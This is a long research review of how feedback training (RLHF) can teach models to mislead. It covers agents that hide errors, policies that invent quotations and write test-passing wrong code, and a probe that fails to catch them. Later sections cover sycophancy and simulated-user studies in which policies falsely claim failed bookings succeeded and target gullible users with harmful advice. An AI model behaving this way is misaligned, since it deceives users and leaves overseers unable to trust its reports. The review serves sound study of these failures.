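Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF uses the wrong model of the rater. If a designer knew $B$ exactly, including how likely the rater thinks it is that a silent log hides a failure, the designer could learn from the ratings the average value of the runs that could have produced each log, weighted by the rater's beliefs. The designer could then try to work out the value of each run from those averages.

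This works if only one set of values fits the ratings. Adding a function $D(s)$ to the true values leaves every rating unchanged if

$$\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,D(s)=0\quad\text{for every observation } o$$

Lang and colleagues also assume that a run's value is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, so $D$ must have that form too. The *ambiguity* is the set of functions that meet both conditions. They prove that the ratings determine the true values, up to a constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only the zero function.

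In the NumPy example, it does. The only log with two explanations is the one that mentions just Python. The designer can work out the value of stopping there from other logs, which reveal the rewards of all the states that value depends on. If stopping adds nothing and the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, a rating of 4.5 points implies that a silent installation is worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

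The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The designer can infer only an average of the values of these two outcomes from the ratings. Both values are really 10, but if the rater thinks the outcomes equally likely, values of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with suppressed errors would produce the same ratings. At a 50% chance of success, a designer who settled on those values would score normal logging at −1.5 and suppressing errors at 8. The agent would learn to suppress errors even though the designer had described the rater's beliefs correctly.

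Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen a bad policy. Using the rater's true beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, but in the CUDA example the agent still hid errors with even odds. The team attributes one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too. The paper also gives a case where some of the values that fit the ratings lead to a worse policy than ignoring the problem would.

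The paper proves that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the designer's assumptions about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values.

### Values or mistakes?

Designers can't reliably learn raters' beliefs from the same ratings, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to identical approvals. A rater who approves a silent log may want CUDA to work and have missed the failure, or may prefer short logs and have judged this one correctly.

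Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They split a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer who knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ completely looks for pairs with

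$$p(R)=\pi$$

Every reward function fits the person's behaviour $\pi$ under some planner, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. Choosing a cautious course of action doesn't solve the problem either. Whatever the observer does, there is a reward function that fits the behaviour and under which the shortfall from the best achievable result is at least half of what the worst possible mistake would produce.

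Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
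- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and fails every time.

For any sensible account of someone's values and errors, there is another of about the same length in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in exactly the wrong way. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, citing examples from psychology, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

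Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply. Asking people doesn't remove the need, since their answers are also behaviour and depend on how the question is worded. Yet people routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, and hope that a minimal set would let an observer work out the rest from data.

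### How modest the assumptions could be

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to reduce what a designer has to assume about raters. Nobody holds probabilities over every possible sequence of computer states, so in their model raters think in terms of features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security hole. A run has true feature strengths $\lambda_i$, while the rater who sees it believes in strengths $\epsilon_i$. The same weights $w_i$ give both the true value and the rating:

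$$\text{true value}=\sum_i \lambda_i w_i \qquad\qquad \text{rating}=\sum_i \epsilon_i w_i$$

The weights represent the rater's values, and the difference between $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ represents the rater's mistakes. If the designer knows both sets of strengths, only the weights are unknown. Lang and Forré prove that the ratings determine the true value of every run if each true feature list is a weighted sum of believed ones. Roughly, this requires raters to have recognised enough different features at some point, but not necessarily every time they appeared.

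In one of their examples, a rater looks at four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Because the rater never believes that a hole is present, no rating depends on the weight the reward gives to holes, and even a reward that favours holes fits the feedback perfectly. Adding a fifth block in which the rater notices a hole fixes this.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that valid code earns 3 points and a hole subtracts 10. The rater gives −7 to the valid block whose hole they noticed and 3 to the valid block whose hole they missed. The designer knows that the noticed hole is the only difference the rater saw between the two blocks, so a hole's weight must be −10. The designer can then correct the second score from 3 to −7, although the rater never changed it.

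Assumptions about what people want can also replace missing data. In another example, a child's ratings of four stories determine how much she likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. If the only scary story is missing, her taste for scariness is unknown. But if the designer assumes that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the other three ratings give the same answer as all four. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the answer is only as accurate as the assumption.

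To specify this model exactly, the designer must still know which features matter, which are present and which the rater noticed. Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the exact model allows, which they call *covering* the exact model. If the ratings leave no ambiguity in the broader model, any weights in it that fit the ratings give the correct true values. But a broader model may be more ambiguous, so it may need more varied ratings.

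They tentatively propose building the broader model from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on general data. Research on such models has found that simple linear maps can translate parts of their internal activity into concepts people recognise. If similar maps could recover the features that raters use, designers would not have to list those features by hand.

This answers Armstrong and Mindermann in the way they hoped, by adding assumptions. It assumes that a person's values are a weighted sum of features and that a foundation model represents the right features, and ratings cannot confirm either. For the missed security hole, the foundation model would have to represent both that the hole is there and that the rater thinks it isn't. If it didn't represent the hole, the designer would have no reason to lower the score, and if it didn't represent the rater's mistaken belief,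 the designer would take the rating of 3 as evidence that the rater doesn't mind security holes.

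## Do people approve more wrong answers after feedback training?

Lang and colleagues proved that training on approval can reward a policy for hiding its failures. The best-known experiment on how often trained models mislead real people comes from Wen and colleagues. They trained two language models on automatic stand-ins for human approval and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training. In all three settings, people approved more of the wrong outputs after training. A later team found that, in the question-answering runs, neither the policy nor its reward model had received enough text to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models did mislead people, but the result may be weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed.

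### Two tasks with an answer key

To measure mistaken approval, researchers need tasks that are hard enough to fool people but have known answers. The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each question. Of the four options, Wen's team kept the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to choose one and write an argument for it. The true reward, $R^*$, was 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the argument.

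The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and checks the output. The policy had to write a solution in Python, and $R^*$ was 1 only if the program passed every test.

Both policies had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, the team fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For the programming tasks, it fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 correct solutions. The team then trained these starting policies with reinforcement learning.

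### Three stand-ins for approval

The team trained the question-answering policy in two runs, each with a different reward model. The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply. The *task-specific* one learned from 8,525 judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. Khan and colleagues had collected these judgements for a study of AI debate and asked their judges to do their best, without a time limit.

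For programming, the team had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so it imitated the way people check code. In a pilot, evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for that problem, defined as the two that the starting policy's programs passed most often. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Passing the full set of tests had a correlation of 0.49 with people's verdicts.

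None of the three runs included a second round of ratings, so the experiment tests only how one pass of training affects people's judgement. Any conclusion about retraining has to be inferred.

### Evaluators with a time limit and a bonus

The team hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork to judge the answers, gave them ten practice questions each and kept 35. It dropped those who were often wrong, especially those who simply agreed with the model. The 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The team hired another 20 people to judge the programs and kept 10, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Some of those it dropped had submitted work that seemed to be written by ChatGPT.

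Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the whole passage on screen. At 250 words a minute, reading a typical passage takes about 15 minutes, so they had time only to search it for the relevant part. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. They did not know whether an output came from the starting policy or the trained one, and nobody saw the same question twice.

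Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Ratings above 50% counted as approval, so a rating of 50% ("unsure") counted as disapproval.

Right verdicts earned more money. A correct verdict on an answer paid \$3 and anything else \$1.50. The programming scheme also depended on confidence:

| Verdict on a program | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
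| 100% confident | \$9 | \$1 |
| 75% confident | \$4 | \$2 |
| Unsure | \$2 | \$2 |

If $p$ is the chance that a verdict is right, claiming full confidence earns an evaluator $1+8p$ dollars on average, and claiming 75% confidence earns $2+2p$. Even a pure guess, where $p$ is 0.5, earns \$5 on average at full confidence and \$3 at 75%. An evaluator who cared only about money would therefore claim full confidence every time. The team chose the scheme to discourage "unsure" and warned readers not to treat the confidence figures as probabilities. But the scheme gives people a reason to find the right answer, which crowdworkers in ordinary RLHF often lack.

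### What changed after training

The team sampled 250 questions from each dataset and had people judge both policies' outputs. Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely improved.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
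| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate covers all outputs, and the false positive rate covers only wrong ones. (The paper's formulas for both compare $R^*$ with R-train, but its wording and results concern people's verdicts, so R-human seems to be meant.)

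With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The scoring may explain part of this, since it counted an "unsure" verdict on a right answer as a mistake.

The false positive rates are the strongest part of the evidence. The team calculated them only on questions that both the starting and the trained policy got wrong. Each reading question had only one wrong option, so both policies argued for the same wrong answer, and the evaluators approved the trained policy's argument far more often.

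These false positive rates are based on fairly few questions. The team drew 200 questions on which both policies were right or both were wrong, balanced between the two, and then 50 on which the policies differed, so an even balance would leave about 100 questions for each rate. The two question-answering runs began from the same policy, yet its rate is 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, presumably because the questions differed. Sampling can evidently change the rate by several points, but the increases of 18 to 24 points are much larger.

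Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones don't explain the result either. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Tests of the average rise per person gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The programming p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, as might be expected with ten evaluators.

People still made an effort to check answers after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on answers from the model both before and after training. When checking programs, they spent slightly longer on those from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

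A reward model retrained on these verdicts would probably have scored the new behaviour even higher. However, raters usually compare two outputs, and doing so here might have exposed some of the weak arguments.

### How wrong outputs won approval

Wen's team read the reasons the evaluators gave for their verdicts to find out what had persuaded them. The examples in the paper were hand-picked, so they show which kinds of argument worked but not how common each kind was.

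The starting policy already made up evidence, but what it cited was often irrelevant or made no sense. The trained policy made up more convincing evidence. On a question about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read, it defended the wrong answer using invented quotations with many figures for the economic benefits in Britain and Australia. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

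The trained policy also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is harder to catch because the quotation really is in the passage. In one example, the question was whether the Belphins, beings in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both policies wrongly chose aliens and quoted the text. The evaluator noticed that the starting policy's quotation did not rule out robots, but accepted the trained policy's evidence.

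The trained policy's wrong answers were also harder to spot because it tended to stick to its choice and its faulty reasoning about causes was subtler. The starting policy sometimes argued for one option and then drifted into arguing for the other, which helped raters notice the error.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote (usually three to five), while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. One evaluator was 100% confident that a program was correct after it passed four of the evaluator's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem.

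Training rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, and people also write easy tests, so a program that handles simple inputs but fails on difficult ones will pass both. That seems sufficient to explain the finding, though Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict people's tests. The finding still matters because the policy's advantage carried over to the evaluators' own tests, which it had never trained on.

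The programs also became harder to read. The wrong ones had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators could no longer follow the logic, so they relied more on their tests, which the programs passed.

Some familiar warning signs also disappeared. Evaluators often began by looking for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs. In a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema-goers, the starting policy's program checked the two previous customers without making sure there were two, and the evaluator spotted this at once. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious line and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

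### A control trained on the true reward

As a control, the team trained more policies on $R^*$ itself and had people judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than under the stand-in rewards. The team concludes that the earlier policies learned to exploit people's weaknesses because the stand-in rewards were flawed.

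The programming control supports this well. The two runs differed only in whether a program had to pass two easy tests or all the tests to earn reward. The evaluators of the control's programs also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

The question-answering control is weaker because it changed two things at once, rewarding the right choice and no longer rewarding the argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, so many evaluators chose "unsure", which counts as disapproval and automatically lowers the false positive rate. The control shows that a policy with no incentive to argue well does not learn to persuade, but it doesn't test what happens when a policy has to argue well for answers that a sound reward model also checks.

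### A probe that missed the wrong outputs

If people can't spot the wrong outputs, the model's internal activity might reveal them. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a simple detector, called a probe, for "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers train to misbehave, for example by writing flawed code, when a trigger appears in the prompt. To build the probe, they used two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the model's internal activity on one text from its activity on the other to get a direction, then scored new outputs by how far the model's activity lay along that direction.

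That probe separated bad outputs from good ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. This new probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

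They conclude that a method's success at catching deliberately planted misbehaviour is a poor guide to whether it will catch the unintended kind. Their result supports this, at least for this probe, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive. A sleeper agent learns to behave differently when it meets its trigger, so there is a change for a probe to detect. If the trained policy simply could not solve a problem, the same process may have produced its wrong program and its right ones, leaving no sign of deceit for a probe to find. It is also possible that the model did intend to deceive and the probe missed it.

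### What the training runs left out

Wen and colleagues, who published their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), presented the result as a product of standard practice. In earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers had prompted models to deceive, trained them on data that contained deception, or used rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues argued that they did none of this in their own runs.

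Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026). They had planned to build on the experiment and began by running its code for the general reward model. At first the runs matched the paper, with training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen's team had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases, which the team had not known.

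A likely reason is that the code cut the text so that the policy received at most 482 tokens, around a tenth of a typical passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both the full and the cut versions and asked whether the cut one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 86 to 89% of cases. This is a model's judgment, but GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full text, so it was capable of the task.

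The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific one had also been trained on examples without the passage. Without it, a reward model can't tell an invented quotation from a real one, and can only learn what convincing arguments sound like. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, though the critics complain that the paper never mentions the omission. The paper doesn't discuss it or how it might affect the results.

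These faults both encourage persuasion over correctness. A policy that can rarely answer correctly can't get much reward for being right, and a reward model that can't check answers rewards persuasive ones instead. Fresh ratings would not have helped much, because a reward model without the passage can't distinguish true claims about it from false ones.

Yet accuracy could still improve somewhat despite the cuts. Wen's control policy became more accurate when the team trained it on $R^*$. If that run used the same cuts, a policy that answered the remaining 11 to 14% of questions correctly and guessed on the rest would reach about 56 or 57%, slightly better than chance but far below what a policy could reach with the whole passage.

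The programming runs had milder problems. They cut each problem description at 384 tokens, which affected 35% of prompts according to the re-analysis's summary and roughly 30% according to its more detailed check. They also limited programs to 384 tokens, which the critics suggest may have encouraged dense code that is harder for people to read. The critics did not rerun this task. In the forum version of the re-analysis, posted in December 2025, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming effect.

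### A rerun with the full stories

The critics then repaired the question-answering run that used the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full text of the story, so they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can take longer inputs. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original had asked for the answer first. In their new prompts, they described a checker that would mark whether each quotation matched the story, and they told the reward model not to trust quotations that didn't.

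This time, training raised the policy's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%. Chandna and colleagues take this as the opposite of the original result. Some of the gain may have come from the policy learning to finish its answers, though that alone can't explain a final score of 72%. They report in their appendix that accuracy rose from 36% during training, well below the 50% that guessing would give, and that early on the policy often reached its length limit before it had answered.

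To separate the effect of the missing text from that of their other changes, the critics cut the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories account for most of the improvement. Even with the cuts, however, there was no reward hacking as the critics define it, which is a rise in the training reward together with a fall in accuracy.

This ablation weakens claims on both sides. The original result is fragile if a newer model or a different prompt removes it even when the policy and reward model still lack the text. But the ablation also contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim that the hacking was *entirely* due to the missing information, since the hacking did not return when that information was still missing. Either the new model or the new prompts must also have mattered, and the critics did not test these separately. They had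 a small academic budget, and each long run used eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

Their definition is also narrower than the original claim. Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose without a matching gain in correctness, which doesn't require accuracy to fall. If the training reward rose in the ablation while accuracy stayed near 50%, the policy was still earning reward for something other than being right.

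The largest gap is that nobody judged the rerun's outputs. A policy that is right 72% of the time might still have learned to defend its wrong answers more persuasively. The critics argue that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. That makes misleading outputs less likely in the repaired run but doesn't rule them out, because a reward model can reward both accuracy and persuasion.

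Higher accuracy would have reduced the damage even if the false positive rate in the rerun had risen as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

| | Wrong answers, before and after | Wrong answers that people approve, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 48% → 50% | 22% → 35% |
| Rerun, with the original's false positive rates | 51% → 28% | 24% → 20% |

In the original, people would accept many more wrong answers after training than before. In the rerun, they would accept slightly fewer, although each wrong answer was more convincing. The false positive rate would have to reach about 85% for people to accept as many wrong answers as before training. A policy like the rerun's would still be harder to supervise, because its remaining errors would be the ones people miss.

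### The reply from Wen's team

The two teams discussed these points but did not agree, so the critics included a reply from Wen's team in the forum version. The reply says that the reward models were flawed by design because the experiment was a "model organism", a model built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. The team did not prompt the policy to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. It argues that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, since ordinary preference models can be exploited too. It also points out that the reward models' flaws differ from those of the human evaluators, so the policy's success with people was not built into the experiment.

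The reply says that leaving out the passage imitates the position of people with little time, who cannot check a long text against every argument. It also says that common reinforcement learning software truncates long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still truncate them.

The argument about imitating people is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the experiment had the passage and used all their time on it, so a reward model without the passage is a cruder judge. The first author told the critics that judges in Khan and colleagues' debate study had not seen the whole story either. But, as the critics replied, those judges had other help, including a tool that checked quotations.

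The defence of truncation explains how such cuts can happen but doesn't justify them. Llama 2 could take 4,096 tokens, more than eight times what the code allowed. A developer who learned that the policy could answer barely one training question in eight would want to fix that first.

The dispute over the word "unintended" is less important than it looks. If the cuts were a mistake, the misleading behaviour was unintended in the plainest sense, because the developers had not noticed its cause. If the cuts were deliberate, the experiment is closer to the studies it was contrasted with in the original paper. The developers' intentions don't settle whether sound training runs share these faults, which readers need to know to judge what RLHF usually does. The original paper's phrase "standard RLHF pipeline" is a stronger claim than the one defended in the reply.

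### How much of the finding survives

The re-analysis did not cover the human results, so they still stand. Evaluators who had the passage, an incentive to get the answer right and three minutes approved far more wrong answers from the trained policies. Feedback training can therefore produce outputs that mislead people, even when nobody asks for deception. The size of the effect is specific to these runs. The critics think it is probably much larger than it would be in ordinary RLHF, and their rerun gives good reason to agree about the reading questions.

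The programming result is better supported. About two thirds of the problem descriptions reached the policy in full, and the control is cleaner. Its weakness is the hand-made reward, which reproduces one careless habit of raters exactly and so makes that habit easy to exploit. A reward model trained on many people's ratings might be harder to exploit, or might have weaknesses that nobody thought to build into the hand-made one.

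Ordinary training can also resemble the faulty runs in one respect. Developers can give a policy every document it needs and still ask questions it can't answer, and the reward model may not know the answers either. On such questions, a convincing argument may again be the easiest way to earn reward. If so, the cut passages show what happens when a policy doesn't know the answer, and the effect would appear mostly on hard questions. Neither team tested this inference.

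Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, did not compare more and less able evaluators, and asked them only whether an output was right or wrong. They suspect that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. They also warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand could be fooled in the same way the evaluators were.

### Later studies of related behaviour

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human experiment with a repaired training run. Two papers from 2025 tested whether feedback training makes models less honest in other ways, and their results differ.

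*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language. The share of responses with a top rating of 5 rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On a set of political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements) each rose by about 4%. All four also increased substantially on a second set of tests, Marketplace. Wen's team likewise found higher approval combined with worse content. But *Machine Bullshit* measures how often the language appears, not whether it gave anyone a false belief, so it supports only part of their claim.

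*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no such increase. It studied "faking", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives an answer that wouldn't work. It compared six publicly available checkpoints from two model families, some fine-tuned only on examples and others trained further with direct preference optimisation. Those fine-tuned only on examples faked slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.44). With so few models, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. A model could also fake more on harmful requests without arguing more for wrong answers, or the reverse.

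## Training on users' approval, in simulation and in a released assistant

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment were hired annotators. They judged answers to questions they had not asked, and a wrong verdict cost them a few dollars at most. Companies that run chat assistants can also collect ratings more cheaply, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that people press during their own conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that these ratings cost nothing, keep arriving after release and track the satisfaction that companies want to sell.

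A user knows better than any annotator what they wanted from a reply. But they also have a stake in the answer, and the conversation can change their mood, beliefs or plans before they rate it. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a user's messages give it clues about what that user will reward. The distinction between users and annotators isn't sharp, since Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers rated replies in conversations they had started themselves, though they probably had less at stake than users do.

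The usual worry about user ratings is *sycophancy*, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as flattering people or agreeing with their mistakes.

### Agreement in annotators' choices

Annotators already rewarded some agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A regression then predicted the annotator's choice:

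$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

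Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of the annotator's choice, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted it better. No single feature changed the probability that an annotator would choose a reply by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also favoured replies that GPT-4 judged more truthful.

Training can turn raters' modest preference into a large change in a model's behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that optimisation amplifies whatever bias the reward has learned from raters, rather than creating it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of half a point. If the original policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and the KL penalty's coefficient is 0.25, then by the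 formula for RLHF's optimum, the trained policy will agree 65% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also directly compared replies that agreed with a user's mistake and replies that corrected it, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, scored one convincing reply that agreed with the user and two replies that corrected the user.

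- It preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time.
- It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time.

The 95% figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and was compared with a correction that gave no details. The 45% figure may partly reflect ignorance, because the "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true.

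Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, choosing only between the agreeing reply and the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user with the mistaken belief, so the experiment tested whether outsiders could recognise a good argument for something false. Someone who already believed it would probably have found the agreeing reply more appealing.

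Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the team used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated a user's mistaken attribution of a poem less often. That error became more common during reinforcement learning, as did feedback slanted towards the user's opinion of a text. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings were not its only source.

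### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when training uses the users' own ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

1. The latest policy replies to simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns.
2. A language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
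3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counts as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The policy trains to produce more replies like the first group and fewer like the second.

The last step uses Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual replies marked good or bad rather than from compared pairs. The simulated users rated new behaviour in every round, as iterated RLHF requires, and the policy was trained directly on their ratings, without a separate reward model. Any harm therefore came from what the users approved, and collecting fresh ratings from them could not correct it.

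| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or a table | A booking that seems to have worked | To claim success after the booking tool had failed, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
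| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these settings, apart from some of the risky-advice cases and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was considering selling her employer's medication to buy more. The trained policy called the plan clever and told her how to avoid being noticed. The booking result resembles the CUDA example of Lang and colleagues, because the user could not see the tool's error message. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

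#### Picking out the susceptible

Not everyone would give a thumbs-up to encouragement of their addiction, so the team split the therapy users into two groups. Most now rated harmful encouragement badly, while a minority still rewarded it. The policy could read a short profile of each user, and the minority's profiles suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Even when the minority was 2% of users, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The harmful advice is hard to notice. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 100 at random has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

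The policy didn't need the word "gullible" to identify susceptible users. In follow-up tests, where half the users were susceptible, it learned even faster when the only clue was whether a user's profile mentioned liking red or blue. When both groups began with identical messages, the policy had to use a second turn to tell them apart, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others. So a policy can target people without a profile, but its mistakes also affect users who never rewarded the behaviour.

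#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that turned rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the worst conversations, but the policy could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

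Filtering stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead. After a failed flight booking, it might ask whether they still wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. Users eventually discover that a claimed booking doesn't exist, but if they are talked out of a trip, they may never learn that the tool failed.

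Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. The harmful policies often scored about the same as the original model on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on a test for toxic language. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the differences in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the policy still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting.

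The team also asked one trained policy to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user and often described manipulating the user for their own benefit. This may be evidence of intent, although the team cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

#### What simulated users can't show

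No real person rated anything in these experiments. The researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harmful replies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the policy started from, played the users in three of the four settings, and a policy may learn to please a copy of its starting model more easily than it would learn to please people. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took a risk always had a good experience afterwards. The team admits that these features are unrealistic and says its aim was to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would.

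The study is good evidence that, if some users reward harmful replies and the policy can recognise those users, this kind of training can teach it to target them with such replies. It is poor evidence of how many real users reward harmful replies, or how strongly, and both remain unknown. The team cites Wen and colleagues' human evaluators as support, but those evaluators judged facts and code, and none of them had a stake in the answer.

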